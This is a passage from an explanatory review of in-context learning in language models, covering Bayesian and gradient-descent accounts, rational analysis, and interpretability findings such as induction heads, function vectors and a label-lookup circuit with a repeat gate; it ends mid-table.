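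*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes an experiment suited to the first step, using small open models and puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. With two demonstrations, the models solved most puzzles that required the next letter, but did worse when the puzzles required the previous letter. One Gemma model got the changed letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. The researchers then patched activations between "next letter" and "previous letter" prompts that began with the same letters, to find attention heads that carry the rule. The second step would be to disable those heads during an ordinary labelling task.

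## Mathematical accounts of what the model computes

Some researchers describe in-context learning with Bayes' rule, treating the possible tasks as hypotheses. Others describe it with gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust a model's weights in training. Psychologists also use Bayes' rule to model human learning, but this doesn't show that models learn the way people do, because systems that work in very different ways can satisfy the same equation.

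### Averaging over possible tasks

The Bayesian account starts from the fact that most ordinary documents keep to one subject and form. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict text well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, call the kind of document a latent concept, because the text never states it. They argue that a model makes the same inference from a prompt. In their example, the demonstrations are "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the query is "Marie Curie was". Both demonstrations go from name to nationality, so "Polish" is the most likely continuation.

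For a finite list of concepts $\theta$, the prediction is an average:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{answer} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

The overall prediction is an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt. The Bayesian model of the number game averages over sets of numbers in the same way.

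Suppose there are only two concepts, "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation", and they are equally probable at the start. If each demonstration is four times as probable under the first concept, the odds after two demonstrations are 16 to 1, so the first concept has a probability of about 0.94. If the first concept gives "Polish" a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.05, the average weighted by the concepts' probabilities is about 0.76. With more such demonstrations, the average would approach 0.8.

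However, a prompt jumps between examples in ways that ordinary text does not. A biography would not go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps could hide the evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that, given enough demonstrations, the right concept still becomes the most probable if the evidence within each demonstration outweighs the error from the jumps. The evidence comes from the inputs as well as the labels, so longer demonstrations help. The role of the inputs also fits the 2022 finding that random labels often did little harm while unrelated inputs did more.

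To test the theory, they trained small transformers on artificial documents generated from five concepts. The transformers' accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from one concept or when the prompt used a concept absent from training.

The proof assumes that the model predicts its pretraining text perfectly. Any perfect predictor of that text would have to give the averaged answer, whatever its internal workings. An LSTM, an older kind of network without attention, did better than the transformers in these tests, with 96 per cent accuracy on one version of the task compared with 85 per cent for the largest transformer. In Marr's terms, the account describes the problem and its ideal solution. It does not imply that a model keeps a list of concepts or weighs one against another, as a person might when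 deciding what a teacher's examples have in common.

### Identifying a task or learning one

Xie and colleagues' main proof covers only one family of artificial languages, as the number of demonstrations grows without limit. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved a result for a finite number of demonstrations and a much wider range of pretraining text. Like de Wynter, they adapted the PAC definition of learning. They assumed pretraining text is a mixture of tasks, none of them vanishingly rare, and that the tasks are different enough to tell apart. Under these assumptions, the number of demonstrations a model needs grows only moderately (as a polynomial) as the permitted error shrinks.

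In the proof by Wies and colleagues, the demonstrations change only how probable each task is. They conclude that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it", which matches what Pan and colleagues called task recognition. But the proof cannot show that recognition is all that happens in real models, because it assumes that pretraining already contained the task. Wies and colleagues also cite the 2022 random-label experiment in support, but later experiments weakened that evidence.

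The private messages that Kossen and colleagues used are harder for this view to explain. A defender could reply that the concept is broader, such as "say which of two people wrote this", and that the demonstrations fill in the details of each writer's style. The theory allows this, since a concept can be any pattern that generates text. But if filling in those details counts as identifying a task, then "identifying" includes much of what people ordinarily call learning.

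Other Bayesian accounts followed. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), one treats in-context learning as a form of topic modelling, in which the model extracts task-relevant information from the examples.

### A test of Bayesian consistency

A Bayesian learner's predictions must be consistent with one another, and researchers can check this without knowing which concepts the learner uses. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates this with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the rest, one after another. The invented results add no information about the drug, so if the model is Bayesian, its prediction for the last patient should be the same, on average, as its prediction for the next one.

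This is the martingale property. If $Z_i$ is the result for patient $i$ and $n$ results are known, then for every $k$,

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$$

The right side averages over everything the model might generate in between. Suppose the model gives patient 51 a 60 per cent chance of recovery. In one run, the generated patients might raise the figure for patient 100 to 70 per cent, and in another they might lower it to 50, but the average over many runs has to stay at 60. If the average drifts, the model's prediction has changed because of data it generated itself, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

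The tests covered Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, and used three kinds of artificial data. The first kind resembled tosses of a biased coin. Given 50 tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed with two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian predictions in other versions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

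A Bayesian learner should also become more certain at a known rate as data accumulate. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more certain too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the expected rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The longer runs are the weakest part of the evidence, because they give a model more chances to go off course. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going off course at each step has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. They raise this problem in the paper, and kept most runs short and removed outliers because of it. The failures on the bell-curve data are stronger evidence, because they came from runs half as long as the observed data.

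The test also assumes that the learner treats the order of the data as irrelevant. This assumption suits a drug trial but not ordinary text, where order matters a great deal. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the demonstrations in a prompt are not independent of one another under the pretraining distribution, so a Bayesian learner of the kind they describe could fail the test. The result therefore rules out the simple claim that these models treat a list of results as a good statistician would, but it leaves open whether they follow Bayes' rule under other assumptions.

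Failing the test does not show that models differ from people either. Falck and colleagues did not give it to people, and people also departed from the Bayesian calculation in the number game.

### One training step worked by hand

The second account compares in-context learning with ordinary training. Suppose a prompt contains two demonstrations, the input 1 with the answer 2 and the input 2 with the answer 4, and the query is 3. The simplest model for such data multiplies the input by a single weight, $w$. Gradient descent starts from some value of $w$, measures the error on the demonstrations and moves $w$ in the direction that reduces it. With squared error as the loss, $L$, and a step size $\eta$, one step is

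$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2 \qquad\qquad w' = w - \eta \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

Let the starting weight be 0 and the step size 0.2. The model first predicts 0 for both inputs, so its errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input gives −2 and −8, which add up to −10. The new weight is $0 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2$, and the prediction for the query is $2 \times 3 = 6$.

The same answer comes out without any weight. Because $w$ starts at 0, the prediction for a query $x_q$ can be rearranged as

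$$w' x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

This form weights each demonstration's answer by the product of its input and the query, which serves as a measure of their similarity.

| Input | Answer | Similarity to the query (input × 3) | Answer × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The last column adds up to 30, and multiplying by the step size of 0.2 gives 6 again.

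Attention heads do something close to the second calculation, because a head gets its weights by multiplying vectors from the positions it compares. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can have weights that make its output identical to one step of gradient descent. (They average the loss over the demonstrations, so the step size in this example would be 0.4 in their notation.)

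Their layer uses linear attention, which leaves out softmax, the operation that makes a head's weights positive and add up to one. In this small example, an ordinary head could not produce 6 from the answers 2 and 4 without further rescaling, because a weighted average of 2 and 4 always lies between them.

The "similarity" here also differs from the everyday kind, because it is the product of the input and the query. If the query is 3, an input of 10 counts for more than an input of 3, since 10 × 3 is larger than 3 × 3.

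### What small transformers learn to do

Training does not necessarily find the weights that can be built by hand, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on regression problems, each with its own hidden rule. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and it went wrong in the same way when the inputs were larger than those in training. When they corrected the trained weights for scale and averaged them with the hand-built ones, the resulting layer worked just as well. This is unusually strong evidence about which procedure the layer uses, because the weights match as well as the predictions.

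The match with gradient descent becomes looser as the models become more realistic. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and followed a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The agreement was weaker in models with softmax and the other standard parts of a transformer. Von Oswald and colleagues write that their account may explain only a limited part of a complex process.

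Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, found that the method a transformer most resembles depends on how many layers it has. One-layer transformers came closest to one step of gradient descent, although the fit was poor. Those with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, which favours small weights, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting line directly. When the researchers added noise to the answers, a large transformer's predictions matched those of the ideal Bayesian learner. Both accounts can therefore be true of the same model. Bayes' rule describes the best answer, and a regression method describes a way to reach it.

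Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside a trained model. Least squares first computes the sum of each input times its answer (10 in the worked example) and then the weight (2). A small separate network could recover the sum from the model's activations at around layer 7 and the weight at around layer 12, which is the expected order. However, the researchers did not use activation patching to check whether the model relies on these quantities.

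The worked example shows why outputs alone cannot identify the procedure a model uses. Least squares divides 10 by the sum of the squared inputs, 5, and also gets a weight of 2. One gradient step, a sum weighted by similarity and the direct least-squares formula all give 6, and so would a person who noticed that every answer is double its input. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step would give 3 instead, which would distinguish it from least squares.

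The gradient-descent account bears more on whether "learning" is the right word than on how people think. Sewon Min had argued that learning requires a change in the weights. A transformer that worked this way would keep its own weights fixed while updating the weight of a small model held in its activations. That could count as learning without resembling what people do, and nothing in the account suggests that people run gradient descent when they see two examples.

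### Do pretrained language models do the same?

The models in these regression experiments were trained only on problems like those in the test. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that such experiments provide little evidence about models trained on ordinary text. They distinguish the claim that a transformer can have weights that carry out gradient descent from the much stronger claim that pretraining produces such weights. Wies and colleagues make a similar criticism.

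Shen and colleagues support the objection with evidence from LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in two of the matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, but the real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match those in the construction, and matrices with many fewer zeros can have the same product.

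The order of the demonstrations provides better evidence. Order affects in-context learning but not gradient descent on a whole batch, which adds up the errors. Shen and colleagues put eight demonstrations from a news-classification task in ten different orders. LLaMA's output varied more across these orders when they put the demonstrations in its prompt than when they fine-tuned it on them, even with methods that process examples one at a time.

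Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the demonstrations in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave only 42 per cent accuracy on the news task. Fine-tuning on 512 examples gave 69 per cent, which they describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples.

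This is good evidence that prompting LLaMA is not equivalent to fine-tuning it, but weaker evidence against the original theory, in which gradient descent acts on a small model hidden inside the large one. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate that process by fine-tuning one matrix in a single layer, but they could not search every part of the network where such a model might be. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

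### Weight changes that the model never makes

A result from 2025 applies to much more realistic transformers, but at a cost. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that removing part of a prompt and making a particular change to the weights of the next feed-forward block leaves the block's output exactly the same. In the simplest case, the change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,(a' - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

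Here $W$ is the block's first weight matrix, $a$ is the attention output without the demonstrations, and $a'$ is the output with them. Suppose these are single numbers, with $W = 4$, $a = 2$ and $a' = 3$. With the demonstrations, the block computes $4 \times 3 = 12$. The formula adds 2 to the weight, making it 6, so the block computes the same result without the demonstrations, $6 \times 2 = 12$.

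Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the transformer never computes it. They also show that adding the demonstrations one token at a time produces a series of updates that look like gradient descent. As they point out, any series of additions can be written in that form, so the form alone is little evidence of gradient descent. The updates measure how much each new token changes the attention output. They recover a true gradient step on the task only with linear attention and specially chosen weights.

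The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it cannot explain why some models learn from demonstrations and others do not. The required weight change also depends on the query, so each new question needs a new update. After ordinary training, the same weights are used for every later question, and a person who has learned a rule can likewise apply it to many cases. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to other positions in the prompt, later blocks and layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step. The extended version is closer to real models, but it is still an identity.

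### Rational analysis applied to transformers

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used rational analysis to predict when small transformers would memorise their training tasks and when they would generalise to new ones. Rational analysis is a method from the study of human thinking that explains behaviour as the best possible adaptation to a learner's data, given the learner's goal and limits.

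In one of their three tasks, each urn contains its own mixture of coloured balls. The transformer sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next one. A memorising predictor assumes that the urn is one of those in the training data, while a generalising predictor assumes that any mixture is possible and relies on the colours drawn so far.

Suppose there are two colours and the draws are three reds and one blue. If the training data contained only a 90 per cent red urn and a 20 per cent red urn, equally often, the memorising predictor would give the first urn most of the probability and predict red with probability 0.84. The generalising predictor adds one imaginary draw of each colour and gives $4/6$, or 0.67. Both predictors follow Bayes' rule but with different assumptions about which urns exist.

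Wurgaft and colleagues treat the transformer's output as a mixture of the two:

$$\text{prediction} = s\,M + (1 - s)\,G, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

$M$ and $G$ are the memorising and generalising predictions, and $s$ is the share given to memorising. $N$ is the amount of training, and $\eta$ now stands for a balance between two terms. The first, based on $\Delta L$, is memorising's advantage in predicting the training data, which grows with training. The second, based on $\Delta K$, is a penalty for memorising's greater complexity, which rises with the number of tasks to store. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor. They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformers' outputs.

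The equation explains a pattern that had puzzled researchers. With a moderate number of training tasks, a transformer first generalises, because that is simpler, and later switches to memorising, because that predicts its training data better. With many tasks, the switch comes much later. The equation fitted the results closely for all three kinds of task, and in regression it accounted for an average of 97 per cent of the variation in the transformers' predictions. It also worked for amounts of training and numbers of tasks that the researchers had not used to fit it, so the close fit cannot be due only to adjusting the assumptions afterwards.

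Wurgaft and colleagues argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. A transformer that generalises looks irrational if its only goal is to predict its training data, but rational if the goal also includes limiting complexity. This helps reconcile the Bayesian theories with Falck and colleagues' negative result, which concerned one set of assumptions. However, the evidence comes from small transformers and tasks in which two predictors explain nearly all of the model's behaviour, and the fits cover only sequences like those used in training.

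The researchers made these predictions without using the transformers' weights, which is impressive, but it also means that the fit cannot show how a transformer reaches its answers. The complexity penalty measures the length of a strategy written as a compressed computer program, and Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this length is related to how complex the same strategy is for a transformer to implement. They also did not test people on the urns. Even if people had switched strategies at the same points, the equation would fit equally well whether they recalled individual urns, kept a running count of colours or did something else.

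## Tracing the computation inside the model

To find out how a transformer reaches its answers, researchers have to identify the attention heads responsible and test them by intervening on them. Early studies found heads that copy repeated text. Gao and Gao later traced much of the computation for prompts like the restaurant one.

### Heads that continue a repeated pattern

If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again a few lines later, an induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. More generally, if B followed A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely when A appears again.

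Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information to each token about the token before it, so the residual stream at "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came just before. At the second "Mrs", the later head, called the induction head, attends mostly to positions whose recorded previous token matches the current one, so it finds "Dursley" and copies it. The induction head does the same with random tokens, which the model cannot have memorised as a sequence, and Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by this behaviour.

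Induction heads are named by analogy with inductive reasoning, in which a person expects whatever followed A before to follow it again. But the definition depends only on where a head attends and what it copies, so it would still apply if people reasoned differently. The mechanism also produces predictable mistakes. Once induction heads had formed, the model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

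Olsson and colleagues connected these heads with in-context learning by measuring how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage more than doubled in a short period early in training, just as induction heads appeared. One-layer models, which cannot combine two heads in this way, showed little improvement until the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer could form induction heads. In small models without feed-forward blocks, disabling the induction heads removed almost all the advantage. The evidence for large models was only correlational.

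Some induction heads match categories as well as exact tokens. Olsson and colleagues tested a model with 13 billion weights on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "purple frog: 2", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. One head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines in the same category as the current one, and often ignored lines that shared a word with it but belonged to another category.

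Matching exact tokens would not be enough for the restaurant prompt. The prompt ends with an arrow, and "foo" follows two of the earlier arrows while "bar" follows the other two. A head that copied whatever followed an arrow would promote both labels equally, so it could narrow the answer to these two but not choose between them.

### A task stored in one vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model condenses its demonstrations into something that works for any query. One of their prompts is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", and the answer is "Yellow". They ran the demonstrations with a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the residual stream vector at the final arrow in a middle layer. Then they gave the model only "Corn →" and substituted the saved vector at the arrow in the same layer.

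The model no longer had demonstrations to attend to, and the saved vector came from a different query, so it could not contain the answer. Even so, across 18 simple tasks, models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of their ordinary accuracy. With neither the demonstrations nor the vector, they kept only 10 to 20 per cent. The vector could also override demonstrations. When the demonstrations paired letters with the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the query 77 per cent of the time.

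In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced a similar vector to particular heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, such as giving antonyms. They then patched that average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. They made a function vector for GPT-J by adding together the average outputs of the ten most effective of its 448 heads.

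Adding this vector to GPT-J's residual stream raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent without demonstrations, and from 39.1 to 90.8 per cent with shuffled demonstrations. These figures cover only queries that GPT-J could answer with ten correct demonstrations. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After text that introduced a word's meaning, GPT-J gave the antonym 1.5 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2 per cent of the time with it.

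Such a vector may only select an ability that the model already has, since GPT-J had learned about antonyms, translation and capital cities in pretraining. That would be task recognition rather than task learning, and calling the vector the model's understanding of the task would then overstate what it does. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that the vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations and acts like one representative demonstration. If so, it is closer to an average example than to a stated rule. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

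A vector may also carry the general type of answer better than a specific pairing. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) reports that in OPT-1.3B, a small language model, patching the late feed-forward blocks switched the answers from sports to foods in every trial. Patching the residual stream to replace "Tim plays tennis" with "Tim plays basketball" changed the answer to "basketball" in only 62 per cent of trials.

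### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

By 2025, induction heads and function vectors were competing explanations of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two in 12 models with up to seven billion weights. They disabled heads by replacing each head's output with an average, then measured accuracy with ten demonstrations.

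Disabling the heads that contribute most to function vectors lowered accuracy far more than disabling induction heads did. Disabling induction heads lowered accuracy mainly because some of them also contribute to function vectors. In models with more than a billion weights, when Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads active, disabling induction heads had about as little effect as disabling random heads. Much of the conflict with the 2022 result comes from the different measures. Induction heads had more effect on the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens, especially in mid-sized models, while function-vector heads had more effect on few-shot accuracy.

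However, the two kinds of head are related. In the seven models that Yin and Steinhardt tracked during training, many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed later, but none changed in the opposite direction. Induction heads are also essential for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling them reduced two small Qwen2.5 models to guessing on invented token sequences, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

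Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for attention heads that correspond to the two abilities Pan and colleagues had separated with random and invented labels, and reported the results in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. Recognition heads promote the whole set of labels in the demonstrations, while learning heads promote the correct label over the others. When the researchers disabled the top 3 per cent of recognition heads in Llama3-8B, the share of answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 20 per cent. Disabling the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 per cent, but most answers were still permitted labels.

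The induction heads overlapped much more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads, as one would expect from the restaurant prompt. Part of the result follows from the method. Yang and colleagues selected recognition heads by how strongly their output points towards the label words, so removing these heads was likely to make those words less probable. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", disabling the same heads had little effect, so it remains unclear how a model handles labels like "foo" and "bar".

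### Measuring a change in the answer

Gao and Gao took up that problem with three base models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured the model's preference between two labels as a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \ln P(\text{correct label}) - \ln P(\text{other label})$$

The margin is measured in nats, the unit for differences between natural logarithms. A margin of 1 nat means the correct label is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and 2 nats means about 7.4 times. Qwen3-4B's fivefold preference with arbitrary labels corresponds to a margin of about 1.6 nats.

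The table compares twin prompts, which differ in only one respect, and shows how each change affected Qwen3-4B's margin for the label that was correct before the change.

| Change to the prompt | Average shift in the margin (nats) |
|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | −7.18 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 |
| Replace one sentence with another of the same class | +0.08 |

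Swapping the labels reverses the correct answer and changes the ratio between the two labels' probabilities by a factor of about 1,300. Changing the class of one sentence in a prompt with six demonstrations changes the ratio by a factor of about 18. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class has no detectable effect on average, although some replacements could raise the ratio while others lower it.

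The broadest patch at the labels would reproduce the full effect of the exchange in any transformer, so the evidence for the circuit comes from patches that replace only some layers or only one kind of information.

### The restaurant prompt, step by step

Qwen3-4B's layers are numbered 0 to 35. The table applies Gao and Gao's account to the restaurant prompt, where the last comment is a complaint, "bar" marks complaints, and the most recent label is "foo".

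| Heads | Layers | Effect in the restaurant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 repeat detectors | 1–9 | Register that a label has appeared before |
| About 20 writers | 10–23 | Add "complaint" at each "bar" and "praise" at each "foo" |
| Pooling heads | 20–23 | Bring the repeat signal to the final arrow |
| 2 query heads | 22–23 | Add "complaint" at the final arrow |
| About 90 readers | Mostly 21–29 | Attend from the final arrow to "bar" and copy it |
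| 24 brakes | 22–34 | Lower the score of "foo", the latest label |
| Copiers | 30–35 | Help turn what the readers collected into label scores |

After the writers act, the residual stream at each "bar" contains both the label and the class of the comment before it. An attention head can use these separately because it computes both a key for each position, which helps determine how much attention the position gets, and a value, which is the content the head copies. Gao and Gao therefore describe the label positions as a key-value memory, a structure that other researchers compare with human episodic memory.

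Their patches support this division. When they swapped the labels, the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 carried 86 per cent of the effect. In the eight readers with the sharpest attention patterns, the values moved the answer 2.16 nats in the expected direction, while the keys moved it 0.56 nats the other way. When they changed the class instead, the keys of those eight readers moved the answer 0.55 nats in the expected direction, and the values moved it 0.10 nats the other way. The class of a comment therefore affects where readers attend, and the label determines what they copy.

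The two query heads carried 40 per cent of the effect of changing the final comment to the other class. The reader heads then act much like induction heads, except that they match the class of a sentence instead of an exact token. Disabling 20 of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while disabling 20 random heads from the same layers hardly changed it.

This procedure combines two of the candidate explanations for the restaurant prompt. The distinction between complaints and praise comes from pretraining, and the model uses it to find which label to copy. Gao and Gao found no step that resembles fitting a rule or gradient descent. They also report that the models never learned labels based on features such as parity or a word's third letter, which a simple linear test could not detect in the final arrow. When the researchers added the missing class information at the right positions by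 hand, accuracy on parity prompts rose from 50 to 71 per cent, so the rest of the circuit could evidently use the information once it was there.

### The repeat gate

The strength of the lookup varies with the prompt. The model gave the right label about 20 per cent of the time when each class had one demonstration, 60 to 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six. A label that appeared only once was also retrieved correctly if other labels in the prompt repeated, so having more examples of a label does not fully explain the improvement. Gao and Gao concluded that a signal about the whole prompt activates the lookup.

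An attention head's weights must add up to one, so a head that finds nothing useful still has to attend somewhere. The readers put this spare attention on the first token of the prompt, which engineers call an attention sink. The share of a reader's attention that reaches the matching labels is roughly

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{S}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels in the prompt and $n$ is the number that match the query's class. $L$ and $S$ are the head's scores for a matching label and for the first token, relative to a score of 0 for a non-matching label. The remaining positions contribute $r$.

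The restaurant prompt has four labels, two of which match. If $L$ is 2, $r$ is 2 and $S$ is 4, 20 per cent of the reader's attention goes to the two "bar" positions and about 74 per cent goes to the first token. If the repeat signal lowers $S$ to 1, the share on "bar" rises to 69 per cent.

That change of 3 nats is realistic. Gao and Gao found the direction in the residual stream that separates prompts with repeated labels from matched prompts whose labels all differ. When they added it to prompts without repeats, the first token's score relative to a matching label fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. Random changes of the same size moved it by no more than about 0.2 nats. One of these readers normally put 91 per cent of its attention on the first token when no label repeated, and 21 per cent when labels did.

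The explanation of the gate is incomplete. Disabling the 16 repeat detectors removed only about half of the difference in the signal, and Gao and Gao do not know where the other half comes from. In their main test, only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer travelled through the 20 readers they examined.

### Heads that suppress the latest label

The readers favour labels near the end of the prompt. The brakes counter this by lowering the score of the last label. Disabling all 24 brake heads raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while disabling random heads raised it by 0.22 nats. But disabling the brakes also biased the model toward the latest label, so the brakes reduce both the model's confidence and its dependence on order.

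Even with the brakes, order still matters in individual prompts. Rearranging 12 demonstrations left the average margin unchanged, but in half of the prompts the margin shifted by more than a nat. This may explain some of the order effects that researchers had observed without looking inside the model.

Models also make mistakes when demonstrations disagree. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, asked models to work out an arithmetic operation or the meanings of invented words, then made one demonstration wrong. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58, and it still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. When the error made Qwen3-4B switch to a wrong answer on the arithmetic task, that answer followed the faulty demonstration 81 per cent of the time.

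Jiao and colleagues found heads in the early and middle layers that gave too much attention to certain positions, and later heads that shifted support towards the wrong rule. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10 per cent. The experiment did not include people, who might dismiss one odd example among eight as a misprint.

### How much of the answer the named heads carry

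Gao and Gao tested both the parts and the connections between them. In Qwen3-4B, they changed the class of the demonstrations, then patched only the outputs of 20 readers from the changed prompt into the original. This moved the answer by 1.08 of a possible 1.80 nats with rare-word labels, and by 0.54 of a possible 0.95 with simpler invented labels. About 60 per cent of the change therefore passes through those readers.

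They also kept one set of heads and replaced the output of every other head at the final arrow. A set of 79 heads preserved about 60 per cent of the margin. When they added 110 heads that mattered when the labels were ordinary words, the combined 189 heads did better than the intact model on invented labels, because many of the replaced heads normally weaken the correct answer. This is strong evidence that the set is sufficient for the last part of the computation, but it doesn't test the whole circuit, because the model ran normally on the rest of the prompt, including the label positions.

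No single head is necessary. Disabling the most important one in Qwen3-4B reduced the margin by only 0.14 nats. No head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. A few strong readers also could not replace the rest. When the researchers disabled 17 of the 20 readers and amplified the other three, the margin only partly recovered. "The circuit" therefore consists mostly of large groups of heads, unlike an electrical circuit in which every component is indispensable.

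*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why such claims need careful controls. In one test on adding and subtracting clock times, disabling a small group of heads in Qwen2.5-7B badly damaged its answers, and restoring the leading head's activations repaired 82 per cent of the damage. A control showed that this head was carrying something broader than the choice of operation. When Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the addition answer's log-probability rose by 1.21 nats, but an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34.

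Gao and Gao ran a control of this kind by patching from prompts with a same-class replacement. These patches moved the answer by no more than 0.06 nats on average, while patches from prompts with a changed class had large effects. Their claim that the label positions carry class information therefore passes a test that the clock-time head failed.

### What a human analogy would not predict

If models learned from examples as people do, there would be little reason to expect the repeat gate. Someone who had seen one complaint labelled "bar" and one compliment labelled "foo" could probably label another complaint without seeing either word twice. Even if people also become more confident when a pattern repeats, that would not explain why repeating one label helps a model retrieve a different label it has seen only once.

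The default to the first token has no obvious human counterpart either. In Qwen and SmolLM3, that token is just the first word of the prompt, and it has this role because of its position. In Qwen3-4B, removing the content that readers take from it lowered the margin by 0.33 nats when no label repeated, but had no measurable effect when labels repeated. The account also identifies an intervention that no change to the examples could imitate. Adding the repeat signal directly, with the demonstrations unchanged, makes the model more likely to retrieve a label from them.

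Gao and Gao looked for the gate because of the unusual effect of repeated labels; they had not predicted it. A later experiment better supports their explanation of why it exists. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial sentences, and the models developed parts that store and look up labels. No gate formed when copying a label was always rewarded. When the correct label became unpredictable in prompts without repeats, copying was useful only if a label had repeated. Four of five models learned this task, and all four developed a gate.

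### Word labels, model size and instruction tuning

When labels are meaningful words, a model can follow either the demonstrations or the words' usual meanings. Gao and Gao separated these influences with pairs of prompts that differed only in whether labels such as "animal" and "food" were used as usual or swapped. For each prompt, they measured the model's margin in favour of the label shown in the demonstrations. Half the sum of the two margins gives the influence of the demonstrations, and half the difference gives the influence of word meaning. For Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 nats with the usual labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones, which gives about 2.9 for the demonstrations and 2.5 for word meaning.

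| Qwen3 base model | Ordinary labels | Exchanged labels | Follows demonstrations | Follows word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
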